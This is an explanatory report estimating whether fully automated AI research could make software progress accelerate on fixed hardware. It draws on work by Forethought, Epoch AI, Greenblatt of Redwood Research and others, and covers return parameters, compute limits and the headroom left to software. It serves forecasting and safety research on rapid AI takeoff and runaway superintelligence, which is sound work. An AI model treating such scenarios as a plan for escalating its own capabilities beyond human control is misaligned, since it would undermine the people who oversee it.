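Forethought's model combines labour and experiment compute by raising each to a power, with the two powers adding up to 1. At the median values, each power is 0.5, λ for the combined input is 0.6 and β is 0.25. If labour and compute grow together, the returns are 0.6/0.25, or 2.4. If only labour grows, its effective λ is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the returns are 1.2.

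When compute is fixed, even a return of 2.4 to all inputs leaves little margin above the threshold. If labour's power were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the returns to labour would be 0.96 and progress would slow.

Cunningham and colleagues start from the returns to all inputs. They measure growth in research effort as the average growth of human labour, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They then multiply these returns by how much research effort rises when AI capabilities improve, and by how much capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient. Acceleration requires the product to exceed 1, so returns above 1 are not enough on their own.

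The threshold for labour alone can also be too strict for judging whether AI progress as a whole will accelerate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI can raise economic output, which pays for more research, and progress in one field of research can help others. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. An r below 1 rules out acceleration from software alone, but a company's progress could still accelerate if its compute is also growing.

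### Full automation without acceleration

Full automation and accelerating progress are different events, but people often conflate them, partly because the phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers both. METR (2026) found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI research, others for fully autonomous AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A company with no human researchers and an r of 0.7 would meet the first two definitions but not the third, because its progress would slow with each doubling.

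Acceleration doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research tasks, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if their share of tasks shrinks fast enough and AI efficiency rises fast enough.

The threshold of 1 is exact only when people contribute nothing. Under the working definition of full automation, removing the people can still slow progress by almost 25%. Suppose people and AIs are interchangeable, λ is 1, and AIs do three quarters of the work. Doubling the AI workforce then raises total effort by only 75%, so r would have to be above 1.33 for progress to be accelerating at that point. This threshold falls towards 1 as the AI workforce grows and the human share of the work shrinks. With an r of 1.25, progress would slow slightly just after full automation and begin to accelerate once AIs were doing more than 80% of the work.

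## Estimates of the returns from past data

Under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can try to estimate it from past data. Most central estimates for AI fall between 1 and 2, which would mean that progress accelerates after full automation, but most of the intervals around these estimates include 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, whereas r is meant to be used to predict what happens when that growth stops.

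### From two growth rates to an estimate

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveyed the methods and applied them to several kinds of software. All the methods need two time series. One tracks efficiency, such as the compute it takes to train an image classifier to a given accuracy. The other tracks research effort, which usually has to be estimated from the number of people working in the field.

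The simplest method divides one average growth rate by the other, which gives only a rough guide unless both series have grown steadily for some time. Regression also uses the year-to-year variation. Erdil and colleagues add two methods that treat progress as partly random. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable, and Bayesian estimation combines a short history with prior assumptions about λ and β. Randomness matters because progress is uneven. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved fairly smoothly between 2013 and 2024, except for a jump in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. A simple average that included 2020 would give a higher r than one that stopped in 2019.

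Better statistics can't make up for thin data. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice, often no measure of effort makes the model fit significantly better than a version with λ set to zero, in which effort has no effect. This can happen even if research raises efficiency, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, the date predicts efficiency about as well as the number of researchers does. The estimates of r therefore depend heavily on the assumption that growth in effort caused the growth in efficiency.

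### The main estimates

According to Forethought, which collected the results, the 2024 work gave a median r of 1.4 for computer vision. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a standard form of logic puzzle.

Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. Ho and Whitfill fitted the same law of motion to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors.

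| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Central r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Researchers in the field | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | Research effort in the field | 1.6 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Research effort in the field | 1.1 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Research effort in the field | 0.8 | – |
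| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision and reinforcement learning | Papers | 1.2 or more | 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and experiment compute | About 1 | – |

The interval for language models is the only one that lies entirely above 1. Language models are also the most likely basis for automated researchers, so their result should count for more than the one for chess. But Ho and Whitfill got a much lower estimate when they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and its spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year. With a weight of two thirds on compute, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes out just under 1, or half the estimate from papers.

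Cunningham and colleagues use a similar method and estimate that r is about 1. They assume that staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year. They leave out the compute that companies use to run AI researchers, because its share of spending was probably small when the efficiency data were collected. That share may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort has therefore probably been growing by more than threefold a year, and unless efficiency growth has sped up to match, a current estimate of r would be below 1.

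These two estimates are for labour and compute growing together. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, the returns to labour alone would be a third as large, so even the estimate of 1.9 would fall well below 1.

Returns above 1 would not be unusual in computing. Forethought cites Davidson's earlier estimates of r, which were about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, although both may be somewhat too high. Forethought also estimates an r of around 4 for algorithms of all kinds, by comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. This estimate is very rough because few of those programmers were trying to invent better algorithms.

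### How fast algorithms have been improving

Estimates of r for language models depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and current estimates of that growth range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of threefold for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and two estimates for the whole process of making a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is a little over sixfold a year.

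The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. The threefold estimate comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023 and leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of new abilities. But the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates differ even though both cover the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues see the main weakness in the existing data as uncertainty about how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024. Even the threefold estimate for pre-training is imprecise, since its 95% interval for the doubling time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

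Errors in estimates of training compute cause errors in these rates, because outsiders usually measure algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that compute doesn't explain. If they overestimate the compute of recent models but not of older ones, they underestimate algorithmic progress, and if they underestimate the compute of recent models, they overestimate it.

Faster algorithmic progress would raise r only if research effort had not also grown faster. The table shows how much the estimate depends on both growth rates.

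| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

### Errors in counting researchers

Counting authors or papers can make estimates of r too high or too low. Ideas spread between fields, so a count for one field leaves out some of the people responsible for its progress. Transformers, for example, use residual connections (shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train), which owe a lot to work in computer vision. As Chan and colleagues point out, leaving out neighbouring fields doesn't bias the estimate if their workforces grew at the same rate. If those workforces grew more slowly, the count overstates the growth in effort and the estimate of r is too low.

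This probably affects the estimates based on company inputs. Leading companies use the results of academic research, which has likely grown more slowly than their own. Suppose efficiency and company effort both triple each year, but total effort, including academic research, only doubles. The company figures would then give an r of 1, when the true value is 1.6.

This problem is more severe in new fields, where the number of specialists can multiply quickly from almost nothing while the wider group of people with relevant ideas hardly grows. Erdil and colleagues see good arguments for both narrow and broad measures of effort, and the data rarely help to choose between them.

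Using headcounts also assumes that every researcher is equally productive. If the people who join a booming field are less productive than those already in it, effective effort has grown more slowly than the headcount, and the estimate of r is again too low. Counts of papers could instead make the estimate too high. Companies keep much of their work secret, and if the unpublished share has been growing, the number of papers has grown more slowly than effort.

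### Gains that the estimates leave out

Most estimates of r are too low because they measure the efficiency of pre-training and ignore post-training and scaffolding. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement to post-training or scaffolding was often equivalent, within a particular domain, to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally about 100-fold. Another estimate is that moving from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute. But reasoning models take much more compute to run, so a company with fixed hardware could run fewer of them.

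Forethought suggests that post-training and other gains that multiply with better training, such as faster thinking, might raise r by up to a factor of two. It allows up to another factor of two for capabilities that efficiency measures do not capture. This puts its best guess for r between 1 and 4, before any correction for fixed hardware. Both factors are judgements, and the upper end requires both to be near their maximum. If the original count of research effort left out the people working on post-training, adding the gains from their work also requires adding their effort.

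The estimates also use training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently each copy runs. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Better hardware explains part of the fall. Nobody has yet estimated the returns to research on running models more efficiently well enough to say whether they are higher or lower than the returns to research on training.

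### Compute that grew alongside effort

The most serious problem with using these estimates to predict a software intelligence explosion is that compute was growing too. If more compute made some of the past improvements possible, the estimates overstate researchers' contribution, and r would be lower with compute fixed. Staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency have all grown roughly threefold a year, so growth rates alone can't show how much of the efficiency gain came from staff and how much from chips.

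One study estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find which improvements were responsible. They replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older alternatives and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance.

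Most of the components each gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the experiments did not cover brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of almost 300-fold.

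Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gave the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. The gains from improvements to the Transformer since 2017 barely grew with scale. The only other change whose value grew with scale was a better division of compute between larger models and more training data, which contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

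The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a company trains the same kind of Transformer every year and only increases the compute. Its algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against the company's own previous model. If compute stopped growing, the company would keep its existing advantage over the LSTM, but its measured efficiency would stop rising.

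If efficiency and effort both triple each year, r appears to be 1. But if half of the efficiency growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from old ideas helping more at larger scales, efficiency would grow only 1.7-fold a year with fixed compute, and r would be 0.5. Nobody knows what fraction of the actual growth comes from this effect.

The exact numbers from these experiments are uncertain. The largest models had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation, especially of how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might shrink the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the progress. The experiments did not test better data or innovations after 2023, such as reasoning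 models.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggest that the effect on r might be smaller than it looks because researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales only because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. We can't estimate from past data how productive that search would be, since the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

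### Progress towards a fixed target

Progress in image recognition also indicates how much growing compute might matter. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in this field doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. OpenAI's estimate holds the target performance fixed, so it leaves out gains that only appear in larger and more capable systems.

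People debating r online have used this difference to argue for multiplying the estimate by 9/16. Applying this correction directly to the computer vision estimate lowers r from 1.4 to about 0.8, which changes the prediction from acceleration to slowdown.

The correction may be too large. Because matching AlexNet took less compute every year, OpenAI's method measured progress on smaller and smaller training runs. In a software intelligence explosion, the amount of hardware would stay fixed while the models became more capable. If newer algorithms help more at larger scales, progress at fixed compute should be faster than progress towards a fixed target, though slower than progress with growing compute. For vision, that suggests an r between 0.8 and 1.4, if we ignore the differences in the two studies' years and methods.

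Forethought's later model uses a starting r of 1.2, which it reaches by applying this correction along with several other adjustments. The calculation begins with 1.4 for computer vision and doubles it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. Adding post-training raises the estimate to about 4. Slower growth in experiment compute lowers it to 3, and the 9/16 correction for a fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7. It is then reduced to 1.2 because returns fall as software approaches its physical limits.

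The first and last numbers are close only because large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel. The doubling for capabilities is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without the doubling, the final estimate would be 0.6. The model therefore has a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6. In its earlier paper, Forethought adjusted for constant hardware more simply, lowering its best guess from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2.

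### Experiments that would move the estimate

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of the existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead. One set would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data, to separate the effects of methods and data, which normally change together. If data explained most of the gains, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

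Evidence on the gains from better data is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, but the creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. The effect on r would also depend on where better data came from. Filtering web text may give only a one-time gain, and human experts are expensive. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems could help design the practice tasks used in post-training, so progress in data could become part of the feedback loop.

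Another experiment would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they found. If researchers with small budgets did almost as well as those with large ones, the historical estimates would need little correction for fixed compute. If those with small budgets found far fewer improvements, the estimates of r would have to be lowered, perhaps to well below 1.

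Ho and Whitfill also ask how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they often do, a company could keep finding better algorithms without much compute. The Transformer is a discouraging example because its advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at small scales, so researchers with small budgets might have underestimated it. Some algorithms might even look worse than existing ones until someone tries them at large scale.

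Testing this at the largest scale requires enough compute for a leading company's training run, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes. AI agents could replace human researchers in the randomised trials, although agents may depend on compute differently from people. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

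Companies could improve the estimates without running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they split research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. If efficiency turned out to have grown tenfold a year while effort tripled, r for all inputs together would be about 2. If efficiency had only tripled, r would be 1, and holding compute fixed would make it lower.

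## What could change the returns around human-level capability

Past data on the returns to software research come from human workforces. When a company doubled its research staff, it got twice as many people of roughly the same ability, thinking at the same speed. A company whose researchers are AIs could also make each of them faster or more able, and we can learn little from hiring records about how much that would help.

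The threshold of r = 1 depends on the assumption that each doubling of software efficiency doubles effective research labour. If a doubling of efficiency increases labour by more or less than that, the threshold changes.

### From better software to more research labour

Let φ (phi) be the number of times effective research labour doubles when software efficiency doubles once, so that E = kA^φ. Putting this into the law of motion gives:

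(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(φλ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if φλ is greater than β, that is, if r × φ exceeds 1. If r is 0.7, progress accelerates only if φ is above about 1.43. If r is 1.4, a φ of 0.72 is enough. Here r must be the returns to labour alone, because hardware is fixed.

Some published values of r already include φ. Forethought's starting value of 1.2 includes a doubling to allow for more capable models, so in this notation r is 0.6 and φ is 2. Multiplying 1.2 by 2 would count the same gain twice.

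### Copies, speed and ability

The value of φ depends on how a company uses its software gains. Suppose a better training method lets it reach today's capability with a quarter of the training compute. It could train an equally capable model and run more copies of it. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, and the usual rule is to scale both by the same factor. A quarter of the compute then means a model half the size, which takes half as much compute to run, so the company can run twice as many copies and φ is 0.5. If the whole saving came from making the model smaller, it could run four times as many copies and φ would be 1.

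Forethought also checks its result without any allowance for ability. It starts from the r of 1.4 for computer vision and lowers it to about 1 for the weaker conversion into copies. It then raises the figure to between 1 and 2 for other ways of cutting running costs, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely or sending easy tasks to smaller models. Forethought concludes that acceleration is fairly likely even on this basis. But the check leaves out the corrections for fixed compute that Forethought applies to its main estimate, which would lower the range to about 0.4 to 0.8.

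Making each copy faster helps more than adding copies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, assumes that multiplying the number of copies by n helps as much as making every copy n^0.7 times as fast. On this assumption, doubling the number of copies helps only as much as making each one about 1.6 times as fast.

Speed is harder to gain, though. A model's layers have to run one after another, and shrinking the model shortens that sequence only a little. Greenblatt roughly guesses that when a model needs an eighth as much compute to run, each copy becomes twice as fast. The same chips can then run four times as many copies, each at double speed, and research labour rises by a factor of 4^0.7 × 2, or about 5.3. Greenblatt also guesses that running efficiency is somewhat easier to improve than training efficiency, so the work needed to double training efficiency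 could instead raise running efficiency 2.4-fold. Together these guesses give a φ of exactly 1, which Greenblatt calls a coincidence.

A small allowance for more capable models and for techniques aimed purely at speed raises Greenblatt's estimate of φ to about 1.1. The least certain step is converting training efficiency to running costs, where Greenblatt finds exponents from 0.5 to 2 plausible. That range would put φ between 0.4 and 1.6 before the allowance.

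The company could also keep its training compute constant and use the better method to train a more capable model. Forethought's φ of 2 comes from this option. It means that doubling the effective compute used to train a model helps research as much as quadrupling the number of copies of the old model.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt combined φ with recent trends to judge whether software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. Algorithmic efficiency had been growing three- to fourfold a year. The number of people working on language models had been tripling each year, but Greenblatt thought their average quality was falling and counted the growth as twofold. After the penalty for working in parallel, this was equivalent to speeding up a fixed staff 1.6-fold each year. Compute had been growing fourfold a year. Greenblatt also guessed, partly from polls, that researchers with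 a tenth of the compute would progress 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

The calculation estimated how much doubling labour would raise the rate of algorithmic progress, with more than a doubling favouring acceleration. The central estimate was a factor of 2.3. Assuming that researchers would be 3 times slower with a tenth of the compute, instead of 2.5 times, lowered it to 1.56, which does not favour acceleration. Greenblatt put the probability at roughly 50% that a software-only acceleration would raise effective compute more than 500-fold above trend, or about five years' worth of algorithmic progress. This is a more demanding condition than r × φ being above 1 at the start.

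Both answers came from a faulty formula, as Greenblatt later accepted. It compared a year's growth in efficiency with a year's growth in inputs, so the result depended on the length of the period. The same data in half-year steps would have given 1.87 instead of 2.3, which would have reversed the conclusion.

Dividing one growth rate by the other avoids this problem. With efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, the returns to all inputs are 1.5, and the returns to labour alone are 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. Under the more pessimistic assumption about compute, they are 0.72. The table shows both values multiplied by different estimates of φ.

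| φ | What it assumes | r × φ if r is 0.9 | r × φ if r is 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | More copies and faster copies only | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1.1 | A small allowance for ability as well | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1.4 | Doubling efficiency is worth four times the copies | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| 2.0 | Doubling efficiency is worth four times the speed | 1.80 | 1.44 |

Greenblatt's own φ of 1.1 puts the central case almost at the threshold. After hearing Davidson's argument that more capable models matter a lot, Greenblatt moved φ towards 2 and the probability to perhaps 60%. But Davidson's claim was about copies, and under Greenblatt's penalty for parallel work, four times as many copies are worth only a 2.6-fold increase in speed, which gives a φ of 1.4 rather than 2. At that value, acceleration still follows in the central case but has only about even odds in the pessimistic case.

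### How large the workforce could be

The value of extra copies also depends on how many a company already has. Chan and colleagues estimated OpenAI's number at the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

That estimate treats the tokens a model produces in a run of up to eight hours as a day of expert work, which will be true only once models work as well as experts. It also counts all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, though the company would presumably want to keep most of it for paying customers. If 5% of it went to research, the central estimate would be 1 million.

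In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt reaches the same number by a different method. At full automation, a company might run the equivalent of 20,000 AIs, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working 50 times as fast. The factor of 50 comes from working around the clock (3x), thinking faster (5x), coordinating better (2x) and switching to cheaper, faster models for easy steps (2x). These multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50.

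With the exponent of 0.7, these 20,000 fast researchers would get about three times as much done as a million at human speed. The data come from companies that employ thousands of people, so it is hard to know whether any such exponent holds for workforces of this size. Davidson prefers 0.4, which implies that a thousand researchers get only as much done as one working 16 times as fast. Greenblatt considers that implausible for the first thousand researchers but reasonable for additions to an already large workforce.

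The initial size of the workforce enters the equation through k, but it can also affect φ indirectly. A company with a million AI researchers would gain little from adding a second million, so it would have good reason to use its software gains to make the existing ones faster and more capable instead.

### Whether ability is worth more than numbers

A thousand mediocre mathematicians might never find a proof that one excellent mathematician finds in a year. Chan and colleagues think the same may be true of AI research, in which case more capable models would add more to effective labour than their simple assumption of φ = 1 implies. A more able researcher may also find easy discoveries that everyone before had missed. If each new AI is the most capable researcher so far, it might start with a fresh supply of such discoveries, and estimates based on how quickly human researchers run out of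 ideas would be too pessimistic.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms could give a company three times as many AI copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able, measured against people in the same profession. The extra copies and speed alone would multiply labour by 2.7, which gives a φ of only 0.43. For φ to reach 1.1, the gain in ability would have to multiply labour by a further factor of 4.7, so each standard deviation would have to be worth as much as working 3.6 times as fast.

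The figure of 1.2 standard deviations is uncertain. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Comparisons based on human brain size or on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, suggest larger gains of 2 to 6 standard deviations for a tenfold increase. Greenblatt gives these less weight, and none of the comparisons, including the exam scores, measures research performance.

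Evidence about the value of ability in research comes mostly from people's impressions of their colleagues. The best researcher at an AI company seems to be far more productive than the median one, although their brains and training are very similar. The benefits of ability show no sign of leveling off at the top of the human range, so they probably continue for some distance beyond it. Greenblatt warns that they could still diminish steeply soon after that, and human data could not show this in advance.

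Forethought converts ability into copies one small step at a time. Even if no number of average researchers could equal a genius, some number should equal one researcher who is slightly above average. The model assumes that every later step is worth as much as the first. Davidson's check suggested that this conversion was too generous. Forethought's median values imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research progress four times as fast. Davidson got a factor of only 2.2 by combining a survey of AI researchers about the value of replacing median staff with top experts and Greenblatt's estimate of the compute needed to cross that gap.

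In Forethought's model, a factor of 2.2 corresponds to a φ of about 1.1 instead of 2. Combined with an r of 0.6, that gives 0.7, so progress would slow from the start. The lower factor may be an underestimate, because Greenblatt assumes that the company spends some of each gain on copies and speed. But the case for acceleration in this model depends heavily on this conversion, and two reasonable methods give estimates of it that differ by almost a factor of two.

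### Experiments or insight

Ability would matter less if progress in AI came mainly from running many experiments. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, an August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described machine learning as a shallow field compared with mathematics. Scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more size, data and compute, were an important discovery but are quick to explain. Greenblatt expects future progress to depend more on good intuitions about experiments and training methods than on deep insights. Greenblatt thinks AIs can already match mediocre researchers in the field, but that mediocre researchers aren't much help.

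Patel objected that the easy ideas may be gone by 2030, and that further progress might then require the kind of depth mathematics requires. Patel also asked why reasoning models had taken so long if skill was what mattered. Many researchers were trying to build them in 2022, but nobody succeeded until much more compute was available. Greenblatt replied that the method would probably have produced interesting results even on GPT-3, but only if researchers had got a great many details right. Plentiful compute let them succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings.

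If Greenblatt is right about this history, skill and compute can partly replace each other, and more capable AIs could make the same discoveries with fewer experiments. That would support a high φ. But in that history, the researchers, who were among the best in the world, did not manage to replace compute with skill. For a company with fixed hardware, the argument therefore depends on AIs being better at this than those researchers were.

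### Gains confined to tasks that are easy to check

AIs learn fastest when a computer can check their work, as it can in much of AI research. For example, a company can ask a model to train a small language model to a given level of performance in as little time as possible, and measure the result. Greenblatt points out that such tasks are in one way better for training than mathematics, because partial progress toward the target can be measured, while half a proof may be worth nothing. Improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another.

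Other parts of the job are harder to check. Patel again uses the example of scaling laws. Someone had to think of asking how model size and data should grow together, and the benefit appeared only in later, larger training runs. Greenblatt agrees that decisions about large experiments are probably the hardest to train for, since a company gets only a few attempts. It could get more attempts by training smaller models more often, though it would give up some performance. Finding bugs in a large run should be easier to train for, because a company could plant subtle errors in its training code and reward a model for spotting them.

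The two mainly disagree about transfer, the extent to which training on checkable tasks improves performance on the rest. Greenblatt expects it to be "pretty good, but not amazing", and notes that models have improved a lot since GPT-4 even where checking is difficult. But φ depends on how much each further gain transfers. Suppose research consists of activities with fixed weights, and more capable models get better at only some of them. With Forethought's r of 0.6 and φ of 2, progress would accelerate only if those activities made up at least 83% of the total weight. Greenblatt's φ of 1.1 would be much less affected, because nearly all of it comes from copies and speed.

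Human data could limit the gains in a similar way. Patel argues that models became good at coding largely because experts wrote solutions and built practice tasks for them, and that AIs may not be able to supply the same judgement about work they haven't learned to do. Greenblatt thinks better methods for building such tasks mattered more than the number of experts, and guesses that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is also a small share of the economy, but the economy would halt without it. Spending shares can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show how easily AI labour could replace the experts.

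### The distance to the limits of software

If r × φ starts above 1, how long it stays there depends on how far software is from its limits. Forethought estimates that distance by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate research fully takes 10^28 operations to train, and matches a human expert while using the same amount of compute to run, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a human's. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, Forethought puts the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

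Human learning isn't optimal either. Forethought lists ways in which software could surpass it.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
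| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between AIs | 3 to 10 times |

The largest entry comes from applying the scaling rules for language models to the brain. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and takes in about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. A language model with 10^14 parameters would normally train on about 2×10^15 tokens, or 20 per parameter. The comparison is loose because the brain may follow quite different rules.

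Multiplied together, the gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI training and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Critics have asked why better learning algorithms should yield at most a 30-fold gain, rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. Davidson conceded that this estimate is especially poorly grounded. It came from asking knowledgeable people for guesses and having others review them, and Forethought describes it as involving a fair amount of guesswork. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 100-fold in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. This is limited evidence, though, because it measures the compute needed to reproduce an old capability. The relevant limit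 is how capable a model one can train with a fixed amount of compute, and there is probably more room for improvement there.

In Forethought's model, r (with φ included) declines steadily to zero at the limit of software improvement. Progress stops accelerating when r drops below 1, which happens after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the limit, using the starting value of r. For a starting value of 1.2, that fraction is one sixth, so progress accelerates for 2.7 orders of magnitude if the limit is 16 away, and for only one if it is 6 away. If human learning turned out to be close to the best possible, with AI just two orders of magnitude behind, acceleration would end after software had improved by a factor of about 2.2.

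Acceleration would last much longer if r started higher. With a starting value of 2, it would last for half the distance. It would also last longer if r stayed roughly constant and then fell sharply near the end. Greenblatt thinks this pattern is more likely, partly because of how progress in semiconductors slowed.

Software progress before full automation also leaves less room for improvement afterward. Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model took a little over 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-3, or somewhat more than 3 × 10^26 operations. If a model trained with 10^27 operations could fully automate research, Forethought's comparison would put it three orders of magnitude behind human learning instead of four. If full automation arrived early and on modest hardware, software would already be better than Forethought assumed, and the automated workforce would have less improvement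 left to find.

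## Limits from experiment compute and from work that must be done in sequence

Forethought and Greenblatt both give labour a fixed weight in AI research, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, no matter how much of it a company has. That may be wrong for a company that automates its research and suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips. Many ideas for improving AI sound plausible, and often only a training run can show which work, so most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for compute. Past progress doesn't rule this out, because experiment compute grew quickly throughout.

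Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expected a shortage of compute to stop a software-only acceleration after software had improved at most about tenfold. Workers and machines are poor substitutes for each other in US manufacturing, and they argued that a similar relationship in AI research would be enough to end the acceleration that early.

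### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists usually combine the two inputs like this:

E = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is research effort, C is experiment compute and L is labour, all equal to 1 at the start. The weights of 0.5 mean that labour and compute matter equally at that point. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C^0.5 × L^0.5, the version Forethought uses. The table shows what happens if labour grows and compute stays fixed.

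| Relationship | σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 2.58 | 35 | No limit |
| Equal exponents | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| Mild complements | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Strict complements | 0 | 1 | 1 |

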